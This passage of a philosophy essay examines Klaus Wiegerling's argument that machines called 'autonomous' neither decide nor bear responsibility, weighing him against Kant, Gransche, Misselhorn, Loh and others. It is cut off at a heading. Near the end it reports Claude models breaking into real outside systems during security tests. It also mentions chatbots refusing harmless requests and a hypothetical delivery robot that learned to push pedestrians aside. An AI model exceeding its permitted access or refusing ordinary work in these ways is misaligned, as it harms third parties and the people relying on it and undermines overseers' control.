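# Klaus Wiegerling's critique of calling machines autonomous

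## Who Wiegerling is and what he thinks "autonomous" means

Klaus Wiegerling, a German philosopher of technology, argues that the machines engineers call "autonomous" are not autonomous in the strict sense. Such a machine may work for hours with nobody steering it, but people wrote the rules it follows and chose the purpose it serves. In his view, it neither decides anything nor is responsible for the result. He makes the argument most fully in a 2024 essay, *Technische Autonomie und das Problem der Widerständigkeit* ("Technical Autonomy and the Problem of Resistance"), published in the journal *Synthesis philosophica*.

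Wiegerling was born in Ludwigshafen in 1954, studied philosophy, comparative literature and folklore in Mainz, and took his doctorate in 1983, according to the entry *Wiegerling, Klaus 1954-* in the library database RelBib. His *Bibliographie (Philosophie/Wissenschaft)* begins with a 1984 book on Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, which describes experience from the point of view of the person having it. After that he wrote mostly about media ethics, and from around 2004 about ubiquitous computing, the plan to build networked computers into rooms and everyday objects so that they work unnoticed. In 2005 and 2006 he also co-wrote reports for Nexus, a research project in Stuttgart on mobile systems that adapt to their surroundings. His book *Philosophie intelligenter Welten* ("Philosophy of Intelligent Worlds") followed in 2011.

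The 2024 essay lists Wiegerling's affiliation as the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) in Karlsruhe, which studies the likely consequences of new technologies. The institute has close ties to politics. Armin Grunwald, who became its head in 1999, took charge of the German parliament's technology assessment office in 2002, according to his DeGEval curriculum vitae, *Prof. Dr. Armin Grunwald*. Wiegerling's late work is more abstract than that setting suggests. In *Exposition einer Theorie der Widerständigkeit* (2021), he developed a theory of "resistance", his term for whatever escapes our will to shape or calculate the world, to criticize the belief that people can make anything they like of nature and themselves. The essay on autonomy applies that theory to computers.

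### Three senses of one word

"Autonomy" comes from the Greek words for "self" and "law", and was first a political term. A state was autonomous when it made its own laws and took none from a foreign power or a tyrant. Bruno Gransche, a philosopher who also works in Karlsruhe, recounts in *Normgiving Technology?* (2024) how Immanuel Kant moved the term from states to persons.

Kant's view is roughly that people act on private rules, which he called maxims, such as "I will lie when it gets me out of trouble". A rational being can ask whether it could want everybody to act on the same maxim, and it has to drop the maxim if it could not. If it could, it can treat the maxim as a law, and it is then autonomous because it obeys a law it has given itself. The opposite is heteronomy, taking one's law from something else, which for Kant includes one's own wishes. A person who reasons "I should not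 lie, because I want to keep my good name" is heteronomous, because the rule depends on that wish. Autonomy in this sense therefore has little to do with doing as one pleases or being left alone. It also doesn't require people to invent their own norms. Gransche points out that people find most of their norms already present in society and tradition, and that they are autonomous in acknowledging some of them as binding on themselves.

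Wiegerling says a being has strong autonomy when it regulates its will by general laws to which it subjects itself. He distinguishes this from weak autonomy, which means voluntarily following given rules. Engineers usually use "autonomous" in a third sense, for a system that carries out a task without explicit commands or supervision. People set the goal and leave the machine to determine how to reach it. "Independent operation" is a good name for this.

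An anti-lock brake illustrates the differences between the senses. It measures how fast each wheel is turning, and when a wheel is about to lock, it releases and reapplies the pressure many times a second while the driver keeps a foot on the pedal. This is independent operation. For weak autonomy, the brake would have to understand the rule "release a wheel that is about to lock" and be able not to follow it. For strong autonomy, it would need a will, and it would have to test its maxims and perhaps conclude that it ought not to stop this particular car. The example comes from *Technikphilosophie im Zeitalter „autonomer Technik“*, a preface that Wiegerling and Radinković (2024) wrote for the same journal issue. They use the brake only to illustrate independent operation, and the applications to weak and strong autonomy are added here.

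### Why a tool cannot refuse

Wiegerling's core argument against calling machines autonomous is that an autonomous technology would pursue its own purposes and would sometimes refuse to serve us when they clashed with ours. So as long as a technology serves us as a tool, the word "autonomous" is strictly speaking false of it. Strong autonomy would also require that the system be affected by what it does and that others be able to call it to account. If a system met all these conditions, he writes, we would have no reason not to treat it as one of us, and he asks why it should then go on supporting our wishes against its own intentions.

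Later in the essay, Wiegerling uses the same thought to accuse engineers of inconsistency. They want to make something that serves us, but they also want it to act autonomously, in which case it would no longer have to comply. An autonomous brake could then fail to release the pressure, which a driver wants it to do every time. Gransche gives the example of a car that refuses to go to Munich today because it would rather rev its engine and enjoy the vibration. He calls such systems nonsensical and no longer useful.

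This argument may only define "tool" without proving anything about machines. If a tool is by definition something that cannot refuse, and an autonomous being is something that can, then no tool is autonomous, but the argument does not establish which machines are tools. If a tool is instead anything people use for their own ends, the argument fails, because people use one another that way every day. Aristotle called the slave a living tool, yet the slave had the same capacity for self-legislation as the master, so serving someone else's ends does not show an inability to refuse.

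Wiegerling limits his claim to "as long as" technology serves as a tool, a condition that is easy to miss. Read that way, his argument shows that no one can coherently ask an engineer for a machine that always serves and is also free to decline. I think that is a real but small result, and it leaves open what some future machine could be.

Today's chatbots make the refusal criterion harder to apply, because they often refuse requests. Wiegerling does not discuss this; he mentions ChatGPT only at the start of the essay, as a consistent continuation of existing research. A chatbot asked how to make a nerve agent will decline, often with reasons, because its developers showed it requests it should turn down and rewarded it for doing so. This does not make it autonomous on Wiegerling's account. He says that autonomy would exist *only when* the technology also refuses, which makes refusal necessary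 but not sufficient. Autonomy also requires having one's own purposes, and a chatbot that refuses a request is serving its developer's, much as a cash machine serves the bank when it declines a withdrawal.

That answer depends entirely on what "own" means. People get many of their purposes from parents and schools, so where a purpose came from can't determine whether it is someone's own. The difference must be what the holder can do with the purpose afterwards, such as examine it or give it up. Chatbots sometimes refuse harmless requests that their developers wanted them to answer, so not every refusal serves the developer. But such a refusal is a malfunction, which doesn't give the chatbot a purpose of its own.

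Gransche's test, which is sharper than refusal, is whether someone can hold that a rule is valid for everybody, herself included, and still set it aside just this once. He says no robot could judge like that. A language model can now write such a sentence on request, so producing the words is not enough to pass the test. Something also has to do the judging, which leads to Wiegerling's other argument.

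### Following a rule voluntarily

Every computer follows rules, so it is banal to say that a system does. Wiegerling asks what the word "voluntary" adds and identifies two requirements.

Wiegerling's first requirement for autonomy is insight into the rule being followed, which he thinks presupposes self-consciousness. He draws on Kant's synthetic unity of apperception, the idea that my experiences belong together as mine because an "I think" can accompany each of them, even when I am not attending to it. A being without this unity could carry out a rule but could not grasp that it was the one following it. The second requirement is that nothing forces the action. We carry out our will by doing something we could also have left undone.

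He then considers the objection that computation does not compel in the way that one gear pushes another, because if-then relations are logical and timeless, even though physical processes carry them out. A defender of the machines might also say that advanced systems vary their rules when the data change, rather like a computer game in which the player can only find the solution by changing level. Wiegerling responds by asking what changing such rules has to do with voluntariness and insight.

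A rhetorical question is a weak argument, but the brake example helps to complete it. A newer model might detect a wet road and change the point at which it releases the wheel. It would then be following a different rule, plus a further rule about when to switch, and it would have no more insight into that further rule than into the others.

Adding a random generator does not make a machine autonomous either. A programmer could let chance pick a value from which new if-then chains start, so that the outcome is no longer fixed in advance. If the brake drew a random number and left the pressure on one time in a thousand, it would occasionally "refrain", but not for any reason of its own. This seems right, but it creates a difficulty for anyone who defends human freedom, because if chance cannot make a machine free, a gap in the causal order cannot by itself make a person free either.

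Wiegerling claims that a system can try different methods on a problem but cannot judge the problem superfluous and drop it. This is too strong as a description of behaviour, because programmers write routines that abandon a search once continuing would take more effort than the result could be worth. He could answer that the stopping rule is itself a given rule. But then whether a system gives up or carries on doesn't show whether it is autonomous, and his argument rests almost entirely on the requirement of insight. Whether a machine could ever meet that requirement depends on his account of action, for which he takes three criteria from the philosopher Peter Janich.

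### Citizens of two worlds

An obvious objection is that human beings are not fully autonomous either. Genes, upbringing and advertising shape what people want. If people still count as autonomous, it seems arbitrary to say machines can't be just because somebody programmed them.

Wiegerling replies that this misunderstands Kant completely, because Kant never claimed that people were absolutely autonomous. Kant described the human being as a citizen of two worlds. As natural creatures we belong to the phenomenal world, the world as it appears to the senses, where everything has a cause. We also have a share in the noumenal world, which Wiegerling explains as the world of ideas, and so we can start new chains of causes at any time. He thinks people show that they are more than their conditioning when they are also guided by ideas such as justice, freedom and equality. Technical systems do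 not belong to both worlds in this way; their only share in ideas is their mathematics, and they have no insight into it.

A version of this reply works without the metaphysics. Gransche says that autonomous people need not reject their conditioning always, or even usually, as long as they can in principle refuse any social or biological imperative. This answers the objection, because being influenced does not make someone unable to reject the influence.

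The stronger version has a problem. Kant held that we can think the noumenal world but not know it, and that we have to presuppose our freedom when we act, though we cannot prove it. Seen from outside, a brain belongs to the phenomenal world as much as a processor does. So we cannot use the two-worlds doctrine alone to determine which things belong to both worlds, and Wiegerling needs another ground for excluding machines. His ground is that he thinks they lack self-consciousness, but then the exclusion depends on that claim rather than on the doctrine.

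Compatibilists would reject the demand behind the reply. They hold that an action can be free even though earlier causes determined it, provided the causes ran through the agent in the right way. For the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt, roughly, a person acts freely if she wants to be moved by the desire that moves her. Others ask whether she would have acted differently given a good reason to. Neither account needs a second world. The 2024 essay does not discuss compatibilism, but Kant dismissed it in 1788 as a wretched subterfuge. He compared the freedom it offers to that of a turnspit, a device for roasting meat that moves by itself once somebody has wound it up.

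Compatibilists would say that a turnspit responds to no reasons, and they can agree with Wiegerling about the brake. The disagreement starts with a machine that could weigh reasons against its own goal and give the goal up. On the two-worlds view, that machine would still be merely phenomenal whatever it did, while a compatibilist would have to look at how it worked. Christoph von der Malsburg, a neuroinformatics researcher, is closer to the compatibilist view in a September 2026 interview with the German news service hpd, *„Gegenwärtige KI ist nur ein gefährliches Spielzeug in der Hand des Menschen“*. He too denies that today's AI has genuine autonomy, but he does so because it is not anchored in a real and social environment. Better engineering might supply that anchoring, though it could not give a machine a share in the noumenal world.

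### Where his own texts pull apart

In his essay, Wiegerling calls the label "autonomous" false in the strict sense, but the preface is much more permissive. There, Wiegerling and Radinković say that transferring Kant's term to technical systems rests on assumptions that can hardly be considered consistent. But they decline to argue about whether the phrase is appropriate, because engineers and philosophers of technology have both adopted it and they think prescribing a different usage would be pointless. As a warning, they cite Janich, who tried to correct how computer scientists use the word "ontology". So they allow "quasi-metaphorical" talk of autonomous technology wherever a system acts without an explicit command and shows at least some of the expected features, such as constant learning or adaptation to its user. In this sense, an anti-lock brake counts as autonomous at the lowest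 level imaginable.

The two positions do not flatly contradict each other, since a word can be strictly false but acceptable in loose use. The preface also maintains that criticism of concepts is still necessary, because it can uncover problems that matter for building and understanding the technology. But in the essay, Wiegerling says that attributing autonomy to machines has effects. It promises people relief, which can turn into incapacitation, the loss of their competence or standing to decide for themselves. If the word helps bring that about, it is strange to give up so quickly on correcting how people use it.

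The other, more damaging problem is that Wiegerling changes the meaning of "weak autonomy" within the essay. He introduces it as voluntary rule-following, but by the conclusion he uses it for technology that operates independently. The brake operates independently, for example, but follows nothing voluntarily. He concludes that intentionality, the experience of time and other forms of resistance stand in the way of both strong and weak autonomy. This is at least arguable for voluntary rule-following, but it cannot be right for independent operation, because he himself says that independently operating systems exist. His only objection to them at that point is that their independence rests on statistical evaluation of incoming data and not on decisions. That may well be true, but it describes how they operate independently and does not show that they fail to do so. The argument is easier to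 defend if "weak autonomy" keeps its first meaning throughout.

### What others do with the word

Gransche largely agrees with Wiegerling that human autonomy and technical "autonomy" share a word but differ in content, and that designers' specifications determine technical systems however automated they are. But he sees no point in correcting a supposedly wrong usage by appeal to a right one, because someone could always correct Kant the same way by appeal to the older political meaning. He would rather have people understand the metaphor, which presents the robot as like an autonomous person although it isn't one. Mistakes start when people forget that it isn't. This fits the preface better than the essay.

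Gransche draws on the work of Niels Gottschalk-Mazouz, another German philosopher, to list the abilities engineers mean by "autonomous". They include running without a continuous supply of energy, moving without human help, choosing the means to carry out an order, adjusting that choice to circumstances and learning from past failures, but not rejecting the order. A system can have some of these abilities and lack others, and have each to a greater or lesser degree, so "is it autonomous?" often has no yes-or-no answer. This works well for independent operation but fits Kant's sense poorly, because improving these abilities doesn't amount to self-legislation. People do confuse the two senses. Gransche notes that discussions of unmanned vehicles use a well-known scale of *automation* by the engineer Thomas Sheridan as a scale of *autonomy*.

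In *Zwischen System und Verantwortung*, the theologian Elisabeth Gräb-Schmidt explains that the philosophical tradition understands autonomy as a self-limitation that a free being takes on when it recognises the order of laws, rather than as independence. She argues that as machines overtake people in some abilities, the understanding of autonomy shifts from human self-legislation to the self-steering of technological systems, and this worries her. On this view, calling machines autonomous not only overrates them but may also lead people to think of their own autonomy as a superior kind of steering.

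Only Nicole Kunkel proposes a different word. In *Autoregulative Waffensysteme* (2021), she proposes calling weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention "autoregulative". Authors who write about machine autonomy usually begin by saying that they do not mean the philosophical sense, but Kunkel doubts that this helps. In her view, either people still understand the word in that sense and hand machines decisions that machines cannot sensibly make, or the word loses its philosophical meaning and makes human beings seem like machines when it is applied to them again. "Autoregulative" comes from cybernetics, where the stock example is a thermostat, which keeps a room at a temperature somebody else has set. Kunkel widens the term to cover systems that adapt to a changing environment, and she applies it to self-driving vehicles and care robots as well as weapons. All these systems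 pursue goals that others have given them, whereas autonomous agents set their own.

That is almost Wiegerling's distinction, and it classifies the anti-lock brake correctly without any appeal to metaphor. Kunkel concedes that her use stretches the cybernetic term, and she commits only herself to it, so some of what the preface says about the futility of prescribing usage doesn't apply to her. But her word still leaves the hard question of what it would take for a goal to be a system's own.

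## Whether machines act and decide

For Wiegerling, only something that acts can have a goal of its own, and conduct counts as action only if it rests on a decision. A plant that turns towards the light and a sleeper who rolls over merely behave. He thinks machines never act, because what people call a machine's decision is a calculation.

### Deciding and calculating

In a calculation, the inputs and the rule determine the result, so anyone who applies the rule correctly gets the same one. Wiegerling describes a decision as riskier, because whoever decides gives up an option they could have taken, may choose badly, and has to answer for the choice. A decision also breaks off deliberation, and people sometimes decide against their own dispositions and upbringing.

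Suppose a woman has two job offers. She lists pay, commute and colleagues, gives each a weight, and the first job wins by 71 points to 68. So far she has calculated. She still has to decide whether to go by the list, and she may take the second job.

A sceptic would say that her last step was also calculation, with weights she couldn't put into words. Wiegerling says that social psychology can interpret any action, but that such interpretations rest on valuations and do not explain the decision in the situation. He gives little argument for this, and a psychologist could answer that the explanation is merely incomplete. His claim that valuations come before and after a calculation is stronger. Somebody first determined that commuting counts, and somebody has to judge afterwards whether a lead of three points matters. This difference between valuing and calculating holds even if everything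 in the woman's head has a cause.

### Janich's three criteria

Wiegerling takes his test for action from Peter Janich's book *Kultur und Methode* (2006). By this test, someone who acts is responsible for the consequences, sets their own purposes and chooses the means rationally. Wiegerling thinks a machine meets only the last criterion. On responsibility, he asks whether we are supposed to punish a robot by unscrewing its gripper arm.

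A system would set its own purposes only if it had interests and preferences of its own, which Wiegerling thinks no tool can have. He considers whether engineers might design a system of reason whose own interests coincide with the general interests of reason, so that it served itself and us at once. He replies that if the two coincided completely, the system would never have to make itself do the right thing, and its conduct would have no ethical impetus. This is the Kantian thought that "ought" applies only to a being that might want something else. But it doesn't show that the system couldn't set its own purposes. Kant said that no commands apply to a perfectly good will, yet he still called it a will, so a machine that always wanted what reason requires could have purposes without having duties.

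Wiegerling grants that a machine can choose means, but says its goal is fixed. The line between means and purposes is less sharp than this suggests. A coding agent told to speed up a program may first set out to measure where the time goes, and drop that aim once it has the answer. Wiegerling could call such intermediate goals means to the goal the agent received, which seems right, but human purposes are nested too. A woman may want a job for the money and the money for a house. If there is a difference, it is that she can ask whether she wants the final goal, the house, at all.

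### A car that picks a route and brakes

The following example applies Wiegerling's criteria to self-driving cars, which his essay does not discuss. A passenger asks to go to the station. The software compares the ring road with the way through town, finds the ring road congested and routes the car through town. On the way, a man steps off the kerb. The cameras pick up a shape, one program labels it a pedestrian, another predicts where he will be in two seconds, and the car brakes.

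The car makes a rational choice of means when it picks the route, but others set its purposes. The passenger wanted to reach the station, and the manufacturer and the traffic laws put the man's life ahead of punctuality. The car cannot conclude that the trip is pointless because the last train has gone. A programmer could make it check the timetable and offer to turn back, but that would still serve a purpose the programmer had foreseen. Nobody would reproach the car if it braked too late.

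Braking is the harder case, because a human driver also does badly by the criteria. In *Roboterethik*, an overview of robot ethics written in Vienna around 2017, the philosopher Janina Loh points out that a human driver brakes by reflex, while an automated car has time to analyse the situation and respond according to a preset agenda. If action requires a decision, the driver's braking is hardly an action either. The driver is still an agent because she decided to drive, and to drive at that speed past a school, and because she may regret it later. So the criteria classify single movements poorly and work better when applied to what surrounds them in the driver's life.

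### What self-consciousness would require

The self-consciousness that Wiegerling requires for autonomy has at least three features. The first is identity over time, which extends Kant's unity of experience to a being's past and present. The second is the ability to go beyond past experience and bring about something historically new. He thinks there is no action or decision without this ability. The third is intentionality, the way a thought or perception is *about* something. It includes being intent on what does not exist yet, which is how a purpose can guide someone before they achieve it.

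He illustrates the third feature with Edmund Husserl's analysis of hearing a melody. When the third note of a tune sounds, only that note reaches the ear, but the listener hears it as part of a tune. Husserl explained this by retention, the continuing awareness of notes that have just passed, and protention, the anticipation of what is about to come. This is why a wrong note can startle people who have never heard the piece. The notes of a melody never sound all at once, so the listener's consciousness has to put them together.

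Like a human listener, a program that composes music uses earlier notes to predict the next one, and it gives a wrong note a low probability. A follower of Husserl would answer that storing a note is different from hearing it as just past. A recording stores every note of a tune without hearing any of them as past. This objection applies to a recording, but less clearly to a system that continually uses earlier notes to anticipate the next ones. Functionalists, who think that a mental state is whatever plays the right role in a system, would say that such a system might hear a melody if its parts did enough of what ours do. Wiegerling describes what human hearing is like but gives no separate argument against functionalism. He even allows, citing the philosopher of cybernetics Gotthard Günther, that more and more of what once seemed purely subjective is turning out to be objectifiable.

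### Types, events and bodies

Wiegerling thinks that all technology and natural science treat a thing only as a case of some type or pattern, and leave out the concrete quality of the experience. A self-driving car, for example, registers a man in the road only as an instance of "pedestrian". This typological access misses the singular event, which happens once, at one time and in one place. He sees this as a form of resistance that better engineering cannot overcome.

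Wiegerling argues that computer processes are not singular, because it must be possible to run each of them on another system. This supporting argument is weak because it confuses a program with a run of the program. Many orchestras can play the same score, but each performance happens only once. In the same way, a car's braking for a particular man is a single event, even if other cars run the same program.

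People rely on types too. The driver sees "a pedestrian" before she sees anyone in particular. A tracking program can also follow an individual, keeping track of this one man from frame to frame. Wiegerling could reply that coordinates only locate the man, since he distinguishes a position in physical space and time from historical time, which is time that somebody has valued. The driver, for example, may recognise the man as her neighbour, whose wife died last week, and understand why he isn't looking. Wiegerling also says that similarity itself rests on a valuation, and partly on culture, so a computer cannot use counting to settle what belongs to a type. This is a good point about the car, whose software learned "pedestrian" from pictures that people had labelled, but it doesn't show that machines cannot take account of singular circumstances. A language model that somebody told about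 the neighbour's loss could explain his distraction, though it may lack any concern for him.

Some roboticists hope that a body would help machines act and decide, because a robot that moves about and bumps into things learns from its own encounters. Wiegerling responds by distinguishing *Körper*, the body as a doctor measures it from outside, from *Leib*, the lived body that is tired, hungry or in pain. He thinks research on "embodiment" in social robotics addresses only the *Körper*. Any engineer can read the output of a pressure sensor in a robot's hand, but only the person with a burnt hand feels the pain. Hardware wears out, but it does not age as a vulnerable and mortal organism does. Machines also have no moods that spur or block action, whereas a driver who has narrowly missed someone may sit frozen at the next green light.

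This account describes people well. As an argument about machines, it depends on the premise that they experience nothing. That premise is plausible for the car, but Wiegerling applies it to every system that could ever be built. The difference between *Leib* and *Körper* cannot establish that by itself, because we also perceive other people's bodies only from the outside.

### Van Gogh and VP ≠ VNP

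The requirement of historical novelty is easier to test, because Wiegerling draws a checkable consequence from it. He says that an AI can use fragments of existing pictures and computable style preferences to make new pictures in the style of van Gogh, but cannot go beyond van Gogh's art to create something historically new. He compares such pictures to pieces that Bach put together from his existing repertoire for a single Sunday service, and he thinks musicians are right to rarely perform those pieces today.

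The comparison with Bach slightly weakens Wiegerling's case. Bach was certainly acting when he reused old material, so recombination cannot be a sign that nobody is acting. Wiegerling could reply that Bach was able to do more than recombine, and that this ability is what counts, but then the question is whether machines have it too.

Machines acted and decided in November 2026, at least in mathematics. Scott Aaronson reports in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day. The problem concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways of turning a square table of numbers into one number. For a table with *a*, *b* in the first row and *c*, *d* in the second, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables, one picks an entry from every row without using a column twice, multiplies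 the entries, and adds up the products for all possible picks, except that the determinant gives some of the products a minus sign. There is a fast way to compute the determinant. According to Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026), Leslie Valiant conjectured in 1979 that there is no fast way to compute the permanent using only addition and multiplication.

"Fast" here means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*, the number of rows. Aaronson gives Anthropic's lower bound as exp(Ω(log^(4/3) *n*)). This is *n* raised to a power that grows at least in proportion to the cube root of log *n*, so it eventually exceeds any fixed power of *n*. OpenAI's bound, exp(Ω(log^(5/4) *n*)), is slightly weaker because it has the fourth root in place of the cube root. The best known method takes about 2^*n* steps, so the exact number of steps needed is still unknown.

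Zhang (张, 2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* ("Two AI companies publish proofs of VP ≠ VNP on the same day") that an internal Claude model found Anthropic's proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Zhang also reports that Tom Gur, a researcher in Cambridge, thinks the advance goes far beyond earlier mathematical techniques.

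These machine proofs are hard to call pastiche in the way an imitation van Gogh is. Every proof, whether by a human or a machine, could be said only to unfold what the axioms already contain. If that counts as recombination, then human mathematicians recombine too, and Wiegerling's contrast between humans and machines disappears. His essay predates these proofs, and its claim that a calculating system cannot produce anything historically new is false if it refers to results.

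His claim about purposes holds up better. Valiant asked the question, and complexity theorists treated it as important for more than four decades, partly as a warm-up for the more famous P ≠ NP problem, so no machine had to discover that the permanent was worth caring about. Wiegerling also denies that a system ever *sees* that its mathematics is true. The proofs are compatible with that, because Lean can check a proof without anyone seeing that it is true, but they also show how little such insight matters to getting the result. People supplied the question in this case, but that does not show that a machine could never supply one.

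Wiegerling might try to keep the stronger claim for art, where no program can check whether a picture succeeds. Van Gogh was historically new partly because he had a new view of what deserves painting and how. A thousand more sunflower paintings in his style would not add another such view. But much of his importance comes from what later painters and the public made of his work after his death. If other people's valuations can make a work historically new, they could do the same for a machine's picture. Wiegerling's claim then survives only in a narrower form, that the machine has not itself come to value something nobody valued before.

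### Agents that are not persons

Catrin Misselhorn, a German philosopher who works on machine ethics, thinks that machines can act without any of this. Her article in APuZ (2018), a journal of Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, starts from the premise that an agent must be a source of its own behavior and able to act for reasons, and that both abilities come in degrees.

For Misselhorn, a system has the first ability in a simple form if it interacts with its surroundings, adapts to changes and can begin an activity without direct human intervention. It doesn't have to start a chain of causes from nothing. For the second ability, she uses a model that goes back to David Hume, in which a reason combines a belief with a desire. Someone goes to the library, for example, because they want a certain book and believe it is there. She counts the symbolic representations in some software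 as functional equivalents of beliefs, desires and intentions. A care system that represents the patient's autonomy as a value will try to correct any violation it registers. On her account, the system then acts morally in a rudimentary way.

Misselhorn does not think such a system is a person. She says that machines so far lack consciousness and free will, and cannot reflect on their values, justify them or change them. They therefore bear no moral responsibility, and she calls them a special case of moral action without it. She rejects Wiegerling's premise that action is inseparable from responsibility, purposes of one's own and self-consciousness.

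Wiegerling could answer that Misselhorn's "wish" is only a label on a stored value. The system cannot question that value, as Misselhorn agrees, so the value is one more given rule. So far the two differ mainly over how strictly to define "action". Newer machines pose a more serious difficulty for Misselhorn. Chatbots now justify moral judgements on almost any subject and revise them when a user objects. If functional equivalents of beliefs and wishes are enough for acting on reasons, it isn't obvious why a functional equivalent of reflection should not be enough for responsibility. She could reply that a chatbot's justifications may have little to do with what produced its judgement. Whether they do depends on how the system works inside, and Wiegerling's criteria would not help to settle that.

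Loh also treats agency as a matter of degree and describes the steps in more detail. Following the American philosophers Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, Loh calls a machine an operational moral agent when it responds to something morally relevant but stays wholly under its designers' and users' control. A functional moral agent can assess moral challenges itself to some extent. Kismet, a robot head that moves its ears and lips in response to a voice, is operational. The robot Cog counts as very weakly functional because it learned by trying, without specific programming, that a toy car rolls only if pushed from the front or back. Loh classes self-driving cars as operational because, Loh says, they cannot learn. This claim is out of date, since developers now train driving software on large amounts of recorded traffic.

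Child development is probably the strongest argument for Loh's view, although Loh does not put it in this form. A newborn does not act in Wiegerling's sense and a twelve-year-old does, but the change does not happen on any particular day. An account in which acting comes in degrees can describe the years in between. Loh suggests that programming could be seen as a hard form of upbringing, and upbringing as a very soft form of programming. This contradicts Wiegerling's premise that a being either sets its own purposes or merely follows those of others.

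Wiegerling could say that a child already wants things and feels pain, so there is already someone for its upbringing to shape. He could also challenge one of Loh's criteria. Loh proposes that machines belong in the functional group if they run mainly on algorithms that can give different outputs for the same input. But a program that picks its output at random meets this criterion without having learned anything, and Wiegerling has already argued that chance does not amount to a decision.

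Loh and Wiegerling disagree less about purposes than their vocabulary suggests. Loh borrows four kinds of autonomy from the philosopher Stephen Darwall, and thinks machines can imitate two of them, which are following the weightiest reasons and behaving in ways not wholly fixed from outside. Loh expects the other two, defining one's own values and ultimate ends and reflecting on one's principles, to remain human for a long time. Wiegerling would say they will remain human for ever, for reasons that rest on the conditions of self-consciousness.

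### Delegating the plan

In his chapter of Hirsch-Kreinsen and Karačić's *Autonome Systeme und Arbeit* (2019), a volume on autonomous systems at work, the German sociologist of technology Ingo Schulz-Schaeffer treats autonomy as a feature of how people and devices divide an action between them, without considering consciousness. He separates three dimensions: who brings about the change in the world, who steers and controls the process, and whose goals it serves.

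A coffee machine pours the water, so it brings about a change and steers a small part of the action. The user still has control, because she knows how to make coffee and notices when the filter overflows. With a machine that counts a thousand banknotes a minute, she also loses control, since she cannot check the count while it is running. A route planner takes over part of the planning as well. It may send her a way she would never have chosen, because it has data on a traffic jam she doesn't know about. It then serves her goal better than she could, and she is no longer the person who can explain this part of the journey. Schulz-Schaeffer compares this to hiring a lawyer.

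This challenges the premise that one can leave the choice of means to machines and keep all the purposes for people. Schulz-Schaeffer gives the example of a planner that picks a faster train connection with a greater risk of a missed change. The traveller mainly wanted to be on time, and learns only after setting off that the planner favoured speed. By choosing the means, the planner also determined her exact purpose. The same would apply to the car on its way to the station if it saved three minutes by driving past a school.

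Wiegerling could reply that influencing a goal is different from having one. A mountain range influences where people want to build a road, but it has no goal. The planner's priorities came from its developers, and it would not care if the traveller missed her train. This reply supports his verdict that the planner has no purposes of its own, but it doesn't restore the clean division between means and ends. Schulz-Schaeffer also observes that designers build devices for typical actions in typical situations, which is almost Wiegerling's typological access. But he describes human expertise in the same terms. He says a doctor's competence consists in handling typical cases, and she has it before she meets the patient. If typological access rules out decisions, most of what a doctor decides in a working day would not seem to count as a decision either.

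## Who is responsible when an automated system does harm

Responsibility for consequences is the mark of action that matters most outside philosophy, and Wiegerling thinks a machine can hardly have it. A machine calculates and does not decide, so it has made no choice that anyone could hold it responsible for.

### Unscrewing the gripper arm

Wiegerling asks under what conditions anyone could hold a system responsible, and how. He offers unscrewing a robot's gripper arm as an absurd answer. It seems absurd because the owner would have to pay for the repair, while the robot would lose nothing it cares about. Writing about robot weapons in 2007, the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow similarly argued that we can hold someone responsible only if we could punish them, and that we can't punish something that can't suffer.

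This argument ties responsibility too closely to punishment. A hit-and-run driver who dies before trial was still responsible for the accident, although no one can punish him. Punishing a machine can also achieve some of the purposes of punishment. Removing a robot's arm prevents it from hitting anybody else. Engineers who train a system by trial and error lower its score when it does badly, so that it does badly less often. If punishment were only a way of changing future conduct, machines would be ideal candidates for it.

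Most people think that punishment also expresses blame, and blaming someone makes little sense unless they could understand what they did wrong. That understanding is the insight on which Wiegerling's case against machine autonomy already depends. The gripper arm example therefore illustrates his view but adds no new reason for it.

His conclusion is also narrower than it may seem. Suppose a dog breaks its lead, runs into the road and knocks a man off his moped. The dog caused the fall, but nobody thinks it is guilty. Its owner may have done nothing wrong either, if the lead looked sound. She still has to pay, because German law makes the keeper of a pet liable for the harm it does even if she was careful. So one can cause harm without being morally responsible for it, and be liable for harm that one neither caused nor was morally responsible for.

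Wiegerling's argument applies directly only to moral responsibility. A machine that cannot act can still cause harm, as a falling roof tile can. Legislators can require a person to pay compensation for an injury on the basis of almost any connection to it, and his essay does not discuss how they should do so.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004, the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a "responsibility gap". When an ordinary machine hurts someone, we can usually ask whether the operator misused it or the manufacturer built it badly. But a learning machine's behaviour depends partly on what it has learned from data, perhaps after it left the factory, so the manufacturer may be unable to foresee that behaviour and the operator unable to control it. If blame requires foresight and control, nobody will be to blame for some harms.

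A hypothetical delivery robot has learned that pedestrians step aside when it speeds up a little. Nobody programmed it to do this or wanted it to. The engineers rewarded punctual deliveries, and the operator followed the manual. When an old man doesn't step aside, the robot knocks him over.

Wiegerling's denial that robots are agents helps create this responsibility gap and does not close it. If a robot were a responsible agent, we could blame it and there would be no gap. He rules out blaming the robot but leaves open other ways of filling the gap.

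In the same essay, Wiegerling says that networked computer systems have become so complex that even experts can intervene in them only at certain points. He adds that people who leave such systems lose information and options and become socially isolated. He is describing the whole connected environment, not a single robot, and he gives no example. But if he is right, the people who could bear responsibility often lack control over these systems, which cannot bear responsibility themselves.

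The natural reply is that people are responsible for releasing something they cannot control. Someone who lights a bonfire in a dry wood is responsible for the fire it starts, even if they can't predict which tree will catch. The robot's makers knew it would learn things they had not foreseen, and they could have limited its speed or tested it for longer. Wiegerling could accept this reply, since people decided to put the robot on the pavement.

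I think this deals with most supposed gaps, but it makes people responsible for a risk and not for each outcome. If the risk was reasonable and they took proper precautions, they did nothing wrong, and the old man's fall is a misfortune, like an accident in which a careful driver hits a child who runs out between parked cars. Automation still changes something, because nobody may be at fault when well-tested software knocks someone over, whereas a tired courier who did the same would be.

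A developer can still account for conduct that none of its staff intended. After Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests, Anthropic traced the access to a misconfigured test environment and judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, September 2026).

### The 2017 ethics commission

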